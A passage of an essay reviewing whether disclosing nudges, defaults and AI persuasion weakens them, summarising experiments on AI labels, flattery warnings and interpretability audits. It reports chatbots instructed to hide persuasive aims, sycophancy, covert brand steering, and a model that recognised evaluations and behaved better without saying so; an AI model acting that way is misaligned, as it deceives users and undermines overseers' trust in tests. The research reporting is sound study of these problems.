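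Even an honest company may be unable to say accurately how its product influences people. Suppose nobody at the company behind Ruth's app decided to turn walkers into runners. Its engineers trained the software to increase renewals, and the software came to encourage running because users who took it up renewed more often. If asked about the app's purpose, the staff would sincerely say that it helps people exercise. Ruth would learn more from a notice such as "We trained this app to get as many users as possible to renew, and we don't fully know how it does so." This describes what the training rewarded, which the company knows and an inspector can check, without guessing at an intention that nobody had.

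Several kinds of record could support such checks. A chatbot's instructions are the easiest to verify, because an inspector can compare the text a company discloses with the text on its servers. The notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment quoted the chatbot's real instructions, one of which was to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Few companies would want to disclose an instruction like that. But influence can also come from training, and the instructions may not show it. A chatbot told only to be friendly and helpful may have learned to flatter because users gave flattering answers better ratings.

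Training records would show what those ratings rewarded. They could disprove a company's statement that it never rewarded long conversations, but they wouldn't show everything the system had learned. Logs show how the system behaved, and if the company hands over all of them, an inspector can search them for patterns like the shopping assistant's preference for one brand. She could also send in test users who are alike except in one respect. If the system suggested expensive holidays only to those who mentioned a recent divorce, that would be evidence against the company's claim that it doesn't exploit personal difficulties.

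Auditors need claims specific enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standard claims that anyone can "cleanly" verify or falsify. She is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, but the complaint applies at least as well to manipulation. "Our assistant never manipulates users" would be true on some philosophers' definitions and false on others', and auditors couldn't use logs to decide which definition is right. "We did not reward the assistant for keeping users online" has a much clearer meaning. A law that required claims like this one would give inspectors something to check, although companies would no doubt word the claims in their own favor.

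### What reading a model's internals can add

Logs record what a model wrote, but they may not reveal why. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that his team at Anthropic increasingly worries about this. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is a common way to catch problems. But more of the models' thinking now goes unwritten. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He argues that this makes it more urgent to inspect models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

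*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool for doing so. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation in ordinary language, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Among other things, the descriptions revealed traits that a model could infer about a user from context, such as gender or occupation.

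Users can't see inferences of this kind when a system tailors its influence to them. Suppose a company discloses that its assistant doesn't take users' money troubles into account. An inspector runs the tool and finds that, just before the assistant recommends a loan, the descriptions often mention that the user seems desperate for cash. She would have good reason to doubt the disclosure, but she wouldn't have proved it false, because a model can represent a fact without using it. To find out, she could remove the hints of hardship from the conversation, or alter the activation, and see whether the assistant still recommended the loan.

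The tool can also help when a model recognises a test user's conversation as a test and behaves better during it. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. An inspector who found such cases would know to trust her test results less.

But the descriptions may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they confirmed their audit findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already monitors its models in use with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

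These methods are also better at catching a false disclosure than at confirming a true one. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using them to show that a model is misaligned, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). The same is presumably true of hidden purposes. If an inspector searches a companion chatbot's activations for signs that it is trying to keep a user talking and finds none, the chatbot may have no such aim, or she may have missed it. She also needs the company to give her access to the model, and none of the disclosure duties in the table requires companies to give users or journalists that access.

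## Do disclosed defaults and nudges keep working?

Officials and companies will be reluctant to disclose their nudges if disclosure stops the nudges from working. Bovens conjectured that nudges "work best in the dark", which implies that a nudge achieves less the more openly a government points it out. Governments would then have to choose between disclosing a nudge and keeping its full effect. If nudges work just as well when disclosed, governments lose nothing by being open, but it is less clear how a notice helps the person who reads it.

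### Why knowing about a nudge might weaken it

The conjecture relies on the idea that people correct themselves once they see that something other than a reason is influencing them. Bovens gives the example of a man who adds an expensive radio to the car he is buying but would never spend that much on the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, people usually try to be more consistent. They may decline the radio, or decide it is worth the money on either day. So even on Bovens's account, knowing about an influence needn't push people away from the option it favours.

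Till Grüne-Yanoff, whom Ivanković and Engelen quote, describes two ways in which disclosure could weaken a nudge. People may resent being steered and resist, which psychologists call reactance. Or the nudge may stop affecting them once they understand how it works. For example, a smoker who understands why cigarette packets carry frightening pictures may no longer find them frightening. But people may also learn from a disclosure that the nudge serves a purpose they support, and follow it more willingly.

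Experiments that compare only a disclosed default with an undisclosed one can't show whether disclosure weakened the default or lowered participation generally. Suppose that 60 in 100 applicants join a donor register when joining is the default, and 40 in 100 when it isn't. The default effect is the gap of 20 points. If a notice lowered the two figures to 50 and 30, fewer people would join, but the default effect would still be 20 points. An official may care mainly about how many people join, but finding out whether the notice helped people resist the default requires comparing the gap with and without the notice.

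### End-of-life choices under opposite defaults

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, measured the gap. They asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording how someone wants to be treated if they become too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, with an average age of about 50. (The article gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027.) They first chose a general goal: to live as long as possible, to have less pain even if that meant a shorter life, or to leave the matter to others. They then made a similar choice about each of five treatments: resuscitation, dialysis, a feeding tube, intensive care and a ventilator.

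Each participant was randomly assigned a form with either the comfort answers or the life-prolonging answers already ticked. To change an answer, they had to tick another box and initial it. About half of each group read a notice before they started, and the rest read it after they finished. The notice explained what a default is and that other participants had the opposite one. Everyone then filled in the directive again on a form with nothing ticked.

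The table gives the percentage who chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| Form | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, notice not yet read | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| First form, notice already read | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Second form, notice read between the forms | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |
| Second form, notice read before the first form | 53.8 | 45.4 | 8.4 |

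When people read the notice first, the gap shrank by more than two-fifths but didn't close. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that defaults may not depend on deceiving anyone. That seems fair, although the remaining effect was fragile. When they analyzed each treatment separately, it was statistically significant only for dialysis.

The default didn't affect the general goals, however. Between 76 and 82 per cent of every group chose comfort on both forms. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these highly educated participants had firm views about the goal and were willing to make the effort to state it correctly. The default had much more effect on their choices about treatments. Among people who had the life-prolonging default and hadn't yet read the notice, 78 per cent chose comfort as their goal, but on average only 30 per cent chose it for a given treatment.

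The notice raised the share choosing comfort by 11 points among people with the life-prolonging default and by 4 points among people with the comfort default. That is what one would expect if a notice mainly helps people whose default goes against what they want, though the difference could be partly chance.

The second form had no default, so keeping an earlier answer saved no effort. Yet among people who had learned about the first default in between, answers still differed by 11 points depending on which default they had been given. Loewenstein and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the default had changed how people thought about the treatments, people couldn't be bothered to think again, or they wanted to be consistent. The researchers also warn against generalising from hypothetical choices. In an earlier study of seriously ill patients who completed real directives, defaults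 had a large effect even on the general goals.

### When disclosure changed people's choices

The notice in that experiment told people about the defaults but not how defaults sway choices. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, also told people what effect the default-setter wanted. In one experiment, they gave away hot chocolate at an American university. Without a disclosure, everyone took whipped cream when it came by default, and 6 per cent took it when they had to ask. When a sign disclosed the default and its intended effect, 90 per cent took it when it came by default and 2 per cent when they had to ask.

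In another experiment, 779 people imagined renting a flat and chose from 14 upgrades, each of which added a few dollars to the rent. Some people were offered luxuries and others environmentally friendly upgrades. Telling people what the landlord hoped to achieve reduced the average number of luxuries they chose from 6.1 to 4.9, but made no real difference to the number of green upgrades, which stayed just under 8. The disclosure reduced luxury choices about equally whether the luxuries were included by default or had to be requested, so people apparently became no better at resisting the default. Instead, they seem to have learned something about the landlord and bought less from him.

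Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021), in *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?*, found a clearer loss of effect when a default was disclosed. They gave online participants a 50-cent bonus to keep or share with UNICEF. With no nudge, 46.0 per cent gave something. When a full donation was the default, 61.7 per cent did. A third group had the same default but first read that organisations often use defaults to promote certain behaviour and that the method has a large effect. About 50 per cent of this group gave.

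The notice removed about three-quarters of the default's effect, measured against the group with no nudge. This result is borderline, because a difference that large in either direction would turn up about once in 20 experiments even if the notice did nothing. Gråd and colleagues report a figure of one in 40 because they count only differences in one direction. They also tested a message that about 80 per cent of people donate in similar situations, and a question about what would be morally right. Disclosure had no significant effect on either nudge. Gråd and colleagues think this is because both are already obvious attempts at influence, so a notice adds less than it does to a default.

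Their experiment is the main evidence for Bovens's conjecture. Michaelsen found no other experiment on defaults with real stakes in which disclosure made the nudge less effective. He does mention an experiment with a different kind of nudge, in which Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021) used information about other people's choices to steer participants towards a risky lottery with a high payoff. This nudge worked less well when they disclosed it.

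Disclosure has also made people more compliant. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) asked online participants to pick a study to complete. Every study paid for 11 minutes of work, and the researchers preselected the ones that lasted 11 to 13 minutes. One group saw no explanation. Two other groups read the purpose of the preselection. One of these was told that the researchers were explaining it voluntarily, and the other that the law required them to.

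In the first of two experiments, 61 per cent of participants kept the default without a notice, 57 per cent with the "required" notice and 94 per cent with the "voluntary" one. But the voluntary notice was also larger and more colourful. When Paunov and colleagues made the notices equally prominent in the second experiment, the figures were 44, 53 and 71 per cent. About four in five people in both notice groups could then identify the purpose of the default, so better understanding can't explain the voluntary notice's advantage. People seem to have rewarded the researchers for being candid. If so, a law that required everyone to disclose their defaults might remove this benefit.

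### What the results add up to

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) statistically combined the available experiments in a meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*. It covers 23 publications, nearly 16,000 participants and 117 effects, but not the experiment on advance directives. Across the 55 effects on people's actual choices, disclosure made nudges slightly more effective. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations (g = 0.12, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If half of all people followed a nudge without disclosure, a difference of this size would mean that about 55 in 100 followed it with disclosure. Disclosure had no reliable effect on people's opinions, such as how much they trusted the nudger or felt their freedom was threatened.

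The small benefit for choices may not be real. Small studies tended to report larger benefits than big ones, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Bruns and colleagues tried three corrections for this bias. Two estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and they gave −0.09 and −0.04, neither reliably different from zero. The third models how a result's statistical significance affects its chance of being published, and it gave 0.40.

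These corrections can't all be right. Bruns and colleagues note that the third did best in a recent comparison of methods when results varied widely, as they do here. But it raises the estimate only by assuming that significant results are missing from the literature. That would be unusual, though perhaps not absurd in a field where many people hoped to find that disclosure makes no difference. Other comparisons make 0.40 hard to believe. The average was only 0.04 in preregistered experiments. Among experiments that included a group with no nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked equally well.

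Much of the average benefit comes from a mixed category that Bruns and colleagues label "other", where the effect was 0.23, compared with 0.05 or less for choices about health, the environment and helping others. Several experiments in the mixed category used notices that asked participants to help the researchers, and Bruns and colleagues suspect that these requests inflated the result.

Disclosure usually seems to do little to weaken a default when the stakes are low, but the evidence does not rule out exceptions. The less favourable of the two low estimates is compatible with a fall from 50 to about 38 in 100, as large as the one Gråd and colleagues found. The results also varied much more than chance would explain, so some notices may have put people off while others won them over, leaving an average near zero. Little of this can be applied to other nudges or to everyday life, because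 103 of the 117 effects (88 per cent) concern defaults and only two come from field experiments.

In a 2023 book with Sunstein, Michaelsen declared Bovens's conjecture falsified for defaults. He was more cautious in his 2024 review. He still considers the conjecture wrong if it means that nudges fail when people have a fair opportunity to understand them. But if it means that nudges fail when people actually understand them, the experiments haven't refuted it, because few confirmed that participants understood the nudge.

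### Why a nudge might survive disclosure

A disclosed default may keep its effect for at least five reasons. People may not have noticed the disclosure, may have read the default as a recommendation, may agree with it, or may find opting out too much trouble. The notice itself may also have persuaded them. Several of these reasons can apply in one experiment, and even to one person.

In several studies that Michaelsen cites, about half of participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure they had just seen. People also often notice undisclosed defaults, as 71 per cent of students did in a study by Dhingra and colleagues. In experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option unaided, and almost 60 per cent noticed it when a disclosure pointed it out. The "transparent" and "covert" groups may therefore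 differ much less in what they noticed than those labels imply.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a default sways 30 per cent of the people who don't notice it and none of those who do. If a third of people notice it unaided, the default effect will be 20 percentage points. If a disclosure raises that share to 60 per cent, the effect will fall to 12 points. The disclosure would have eliminated the default's influence on everyone it alerted, but an experiment would need about 600 people in each group to detect the fall reliably. Most of the experiments that Bruns and colleagues pooled compared fewer than 450 people across all groups.

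People's failure to take in disclosures can't fully explain why defaults keep working. In the experiment with the imaginary flat, 95 per cent of people knew which amenities came by default. The disclosure changed what they bought and how fair they thought the landlord was, so they had evidently taken it in, but the default effect was still as large as before. Michaelsen also mentions three studies in which people who were aware of the nudge seemed to act much like everyone else.

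If people take a default as advice, disclosing its purpose may strengthen that impression, since they then know what the default-setter wants. But defaults also work when nobody could reasonably take them as advice. Participants in the experiment on advance directives knew that others had the opposite default, and a gap of 9.5 points remained. In another version of Steffel and colleagues' experiment, the landlord admitted that he wanted tenants to choose green upgrades so that he could get a tax break. People chose somewhat fewer upgrades than when he said he wanted to help the environment, but the default had about as much effect in both cases.

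Michaelsen speculates that people's response to a disclosure depends largely on whether the nudge fits their values and interests. The results for luxuries, risky lotteries and life-prolonging treatment all suggest this, but few experiments have measured what people wanted beforehand.

Agreement also can't explain why two *opposite* defaults both keep working. If 90 per cent of people with one default take whipped cream and 2 per cent of people with the other do, they can't all be getting what they wanted, because it was the researchers who decided which default each person faced. Many of them may simply not have cared. Indifference is easy to mistake for agreement in experiments with small stakes, and Michaelsen notes that participants usually have little to lose beyond a few minutes or some money they hadn't expected to receive. (He cites an exception from 2018 in which a default steered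 people into giving up €8 of a €10 fee, and disclosing it made no significant difference.)

**Some defaults and nudges work because resisting them takes effort, which disclosure doesn't reduce.** In *Designing Consent*, a field experiment on the banners that ask website visitors to accept tracking cookies, putting some of the options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards the options that were easier to reach. Visitors could presumably see that some options took extra clicks, but they still had to make those clicks. Similarly, a sign about defaults doesn't remove the brief awkwardness of asking for a drink without the cream.

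Correcting for a default can also be mentally difficult. Steffel and colleagues argue that people faced with a default think first of reasons to keep it, and that these early thoughts count for more. Someone who has read about this may want to correct for it but not know how. To test this, they gave everyone the disclosure but asked some people to write down, before choosing, why they might prefer the standard or upgraded version of each amenity. The default led to 4.4 extra upgrades among people who only read the disclosure, and 2.4 among those who also wrote down reasons. In a follow-up, making people wait at least a minute before choosing had no such effect, so presumably the kind of thinking helped, not the extra time.

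Dropout may have skewed that comparison. About 400 people finished the version without notes but only about 280 finished the version with them, so some of those who disliked writing had probably quit, leaving a more careful group. In the next experiment, everybody wrote notes, some before choosing and others afterwards. The default shifted choices by 2.0 upgrades among people who wrote first and 3.5 among those who wrote later, so writing notes before choosing does seem to have weakened its effect.

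**The notice itself persuades.** The experiments with "voluntary" and "required" notices are good evidence for this explanation. Michaelsen describes an earlier experiment in which Paunov and colleagues tested a disclosure separately from the default, and the disclosure appeared to influence people more. He also warns about demand effects, which occur when participants do what they think the researcher wants. In many of these experiments, the researcher sets the default, benefits from it and decides whether to approve the participants' work for payment, so a notice that explains the default can sound like an instruction. A licensing agency or a shop doesn't usually have this power over people.

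A persuasive notice can also hide a drop in the default's influence. If learning about the default leads 10 people in 100 to reject it, but the notice's friendly wording persuades 10 others to accept it, the number who accept it won't change, so a researcher would see no effect even though the disclosure changed 20 people's minds.

### Welcome or hard to resist

Results like these present the dilemma that Ivanković and Engelen describe. If a nudge still works after it is disclosed, either people accept its goal or they can't easily resist it. The same result could therefore be used to defend defaults or to condemn them.

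The dilemma applies only to people who understood the disclosure and cared about the choice. Someone who missed the notice hasn't welcomed the default, and we don't know whether she could have resisted it. Someone who doesn't mind whether his drink has cream isn't being controlled by the default. A person can also consider a goal legitimate without wanting to serve it, as when an applicant approves of the government seeking more organ donors but doesn't want to be one. If she stays on the register after reading the notice, her approval of the policy doesn't show that the default did her no harm.

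Each answer is probably true of some of the people to whom the dilemma does apply. The experiment on advance directives suggests that a notice helps people most when a default goes against their goals, so some of those who stay with a disclosed default are presumably content with it. The experiments with written notes suggest that others are not. A few notes about the alternatives removed over two-fifths of the default's effect, and they shouldn't have moved people who already wanted the default. A defender of defaults could answer that the writing task created new preferences instead of revealing old ones. To settle this, researchers would need to know what people wanted before they saw the default.

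### An experiment that could tell them apart

Suppose an employer wants more staff to join a pension scheme. A month before anyone sees a form, researchers ask the staff in a separate survey whether they want to join and how much they care. The employer then randomly assigns each person one of three forms. The first makes them tick a box to join, and the second enrols them unless they opt out. The third is the second form with a notice that discloses the default, its purpose and how it works. The choice involves real money, and the researchers gain nothing from what the staff choose.

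The table shows what percentage of each group would end up in the scheme, using invented figures.

| Form | Earlier said they wanted to join | Earlier said they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Must tick a box to join | 50 | 2 |
| Enrolled by default, no notice | 97 | 40 |
| Enrolled by default, notice, if people stay because they welcome it | 97 | 5 |
| Enrolled by default, notice, if the default is hard to resist | 97 | 40 |

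The important figures are in the last column. The default helps people who wanted to join but wouldn't have got round to it, so it makes sense for them to stay after reading the notice. If people who didn't want to join also stay after reading it, they are probably finding the default hard to resist. The totals would be much less informative. If eight in ten employees wanted to join, about 86 per cent would be enrolled without a notice. With a notice, the total would be 79 per cent if all but a few of those who wanted to leave did so, and 86 per cent if the notice led nobody else to leave. An ordinary experiment could easily miss a difference of 7 points.

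The researchers would have to make sure that people understood the notice, but they couldn't just exclude everyone who failed a test on it. Michaelsen points out that if only one group takes such a test, the exclusions leave the groups with different kinds of people. It would be better to have everyone answer a few questions correctly before continuing. One group would get questions about the notice, and the others would get questions about some unrelated part of the form.

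Some people might have changed their minds during the month, so another group should be required to choose with no default. If 5 per cent of those who had said no joined when required to choose, and 40 per cent stayed in under the disclosed default, a change of mind couldn't explain the difference. The researchers could also survey some people only after they had chosen, to check that the early survey hadn't made the others keener to act consistently.

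Two more groups would help to show what makes the default hard to resist. Both would get the notice. One would also get a large button for leaving the scheme with a single click, and the other would write down a reason for joining and a reason for not joining before deciding. If many more of the reluctant employees left when they had the button, the effort of opting out had been keeping them in. If they left only after writing down their reasons, they had needed help thinking about the choice. A clearer notice would not have helped them much in either case.

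## Do warnings protect people who talk to AI systems?

Unlike a default, which steers people without giving them reasons, a chatbot can offer reasons, flatter people, use what they have told it and finish their sentences. Researchers have tested notices about several of these kinds of influence. Some notices removed about half of the influence, while others had no measurable effect. The difference depends partly on what the notice disclosed.

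### Telling people that an AI is involved

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a short message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

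The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw no label, a difference that could easily be chance. The data make it unlikely that the label reduced the messages' effect by more than about 2 points. Yet 94.6 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it. Many of them must have learned from the label that an AI had written the message, since only 31 per cent of the people without a label guessed this.

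Gallegos and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to every kind of message. They asked for messages based on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can judge without knowing the author, and they think a label might matter more for personal stories. They also collected their data in July 2024, when people had less experience of AI.

Two years later, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI label in live conversations. Each of their 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw the label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout. Their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 points among people who saw no label. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points and ruled out anything larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label didn't make people feel more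 manipulated either, although 97.8 per cent of those who saw it remembered it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 to 99 per cent said afterwards that they had been talking to one, and 29.5 per cent of the people without a label falsely remembered seeing one. This is plausible for chatbots, but it can't explain why the label also failed on written messages, whose authorship most readers hadn't guessed. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, which would explain both results. Identity disclosure, which is most of what Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires of chatbots, gives people little reason to reconsider an argument.

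### Telling people that the chatbot is trying to persuade them

A third group in the British experiment saw the same AI label, but their card also told them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. The card quoted the main instructions, including the one that told the chatbot not to admit it was trying to persuade. Participants couldn't leave the page for ten seconds, and a banner during the chat repeated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion".

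Support rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 issues.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr interpret this using Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's 1994 theory of **persuasion knowledge**, which is what people have learned about how others try to influence them. When people recognise an attempt to influence them, they use this knowledge to reinterpret it. A customer who realises that a compliment is a sales technique stops treating it as information about how she looks in the coat, and may start looking for flaws in whatever the salesman says next. The theory implies that a disclosure should help when it reveals an intention people hadn't noticed, and add little when the intention is already obvious. Susser and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they argue that people can take an influence into account once they know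 about it.

The participants' other answers fit the theory. On seven-point scales, people who had read the chatbot's instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them (by 0.71 points), found the conversation more manipulative (0.62) and argued back more in their heads (0.49). They also felt colder towards the chatbot but weren't significantly angrier. The notice seems to have made them think harder about the arguments rather than rebel against being steered.

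But the researchers asked these questions after measuring support for the policy, so the answers can't show that recognising the attempt caused the resistance. Someone who had already decided that the arguments were weak might have described the conversation as manipulative for that reason. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the notice worked. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose would make most people suspicious, so a notice about a chatbot without such orders might have less effect.

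The chatbot in this experiment also couldn't adapt to the notice unless a participant mentioned it, because its server never received information about which group a participant was in. The result therefore shows how well a notice works against arguments that nobody designed to counter it. On the other hand, participants had to stay for at least two rounds. Outside an experiment, some people would close the chat as soon as they read that it was meant to change their opinion, so the notice would protect them more than the results suggest.

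A much vaguer warning also worked. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking to a chatbot about politics, some participants read that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives other than informing people, can be "prompted" to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning did not describe what their particular chatbot would do. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions.

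Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). The warnings did not significantly affect people's trust in generative AI in general.

Another group in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but they resisted it no better than people who read only the general warning. Their views changed by 3.5 points less than those of people with no warning, compared with 3.2 points less for the general warning alone. These estimates are imprecise, and the general warning's effect in this experiment was borderline, so the extra detail could still reduce the chatbot's influence by a few points. But perhaps people needed only a reminder that a chatbot can have an aim, since the direction would become obvious once it started arguing.

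The figure of 48 per cent is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Measured in points, the combined reduction was 2.06, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change among people who saw no warning. The results differ because one calculation averages percentages and the other averages points, across 32 subgroups whose views changed by very different amounts. Both estimates may also understate the benefit. The chatbots always argued against people with strong views, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Orchinik and Rand accept that the total change therefore does not measure persuasion alone. If the warning had no effect on this natural drift, it must have removed a larger share of the change that the chatbots caused than either estimate indicates.

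### Pointing out tactics during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that shows people which sentences to distrust, which neither of these warnings did. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. For some of them, the interface highlighted manipulative wording as it appeared, named the tactic, explained how it might influence them and identified the hidden aim it might serve. The tactics included flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. People who used the interface moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim than people who didn't, and they judged the chatbot less ethical and less reliable.

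Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 12 volunteers use a prototype. The volunteers read short tags attached to individual messages but mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat, which they found overwhelming. One volunteer had sensed the manipulation but "didn't know how" it was happening until reading the tags. The volunteers saw little point in reading the explanations when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the chatbot's manipulation subtler.

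The effect may have been large partly because the same team designed the interface and the chatbot, so the two were well matched. A tool from an outside developer would have to infer a company's hidden aims, and would sometimes get them wrong.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a detector that runs separately from the chatbot and warns users through an animated dog. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with the chatbot, which sometimes flattered them, claimed human feelings, slipped in content they hadn't asked for, gave harmful guidance or favoured certain brands. The chatbot in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) similarly promoted sponsored books. People without warnings followed 71.7 per cent of the recommendations that the *AI Watchdog* chatbot steered them towards, compared with 53.7 per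 cent for people warned at the moment of manipulation.

Neither briefing people in advance nor making them write a reply to each warning made a significant difference. However, with about 30 people in each group, the experiment couldn't show that requiring a reply was worse than the plain warning.

The plain warnings changed what people did without making them better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one, and those who got warnings reported no greater awareness than anyone else. This fits poorly with the theory of persuasion knowledge, in which recognition comes before a change in behaviour. But people may simply have seen no need to flag messages when the warnings already did so. Flattery was especially hard to spot. Participants flagged 4 per cent of the flattering messages and followed 77 per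 cent of the associated recommendations.

### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied flattery by itself. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI. For a third group, the banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group also read that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

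The AI label again had no measurable effect. The two labels about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But the labels didn't significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right, or make them significantly more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give a false sense of protection.

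The paper gives three possible reasons. First, a label may affect how people judge the chatbot, but flattery works by making them feel understood. None of the labels reduced that feeling. Second, people may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that it is happening to them. Third, a label may make people feel they understand the system, and so rely on it more. Earlier research cited in the paper found that flattery can influence people even when they recognise it as insincere.

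The gap between what people thought of the chatbot and how it influenced them is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The two flattery labels lowered ratings of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. These effects aren't very different, though only those on trust were statistically significant. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that mattered, and their data don't rule out effects of 0.19 or 0.20 on people's belief that they were in the right. The evidence about making amends is stronger, because the data make an improvement of more than 0.09 unlikely with the most severe label.

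Nobody in this experiment talked to a chatbot that didn't flatter, so the results don't show how much the flattery influenced people in the first place. That means a percentage reduction like those from the political experiments can't be calculated. Earlier experiments did find that such flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

### Revealing that a chatbot has been reading the body

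A small study of covert sensing, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 24 people each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing halfway through, after one conversation with it and one without.

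Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the sensing data. Afterwards the difference was only 0.33 points, and ratings were lower overall. But across the whole session, their opinions shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data, and the researchers found no sign that this effect shrank after the disclosure.

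This is weak evidence about disclosure. The informed conversations always came last, because people can't forget what they have been told, and participants may have been tired or used to the chatbot by then. With 24 people, the study could also have missed a substantial drop in the effect on opinions. Still, one participant described a problem that a bigger study would probably find too. This person understood from the disclosure that the chatbot was using the signals, but "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with them, and so had no way to use the information.

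### Warning people about text they help to write

Autocomplete influences people without a conversation. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) asked 2,582 people to write about a public question, some of them with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As they typed, those with the assistant saw suggestions of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing a key. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone.

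In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. They warned some participants before the task that the assistant was biased and told others right after it. Neither disclosure reduced the shift in opinions.

The influence seems to depend partly on writing. In the first experiment, another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. Someone who has typed a case for standardised testing may adjust her opinion to match it, or infer from her essay that she believes it. The arguments she used may also come to mind more easily. Dolan reports that the researchers consider all three explanations possible and didn't design the experiments to distinguish between them.

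A warning would be of limited use in any of these cases. It is meant to make people distrust the assistant, but by the time they state their opinion, the assistant's words are already part of their own essay. However, about 30 per cent of the people who had the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their views still shifted. The suggestions may have changed what they wrote, or reading them may have been enough to shift their views.

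### Flagging a video as fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people can disregard a video after reading that it is fake. In the first two of their three experiments, participants watched a secretly filmed video of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. In the third, they watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake".

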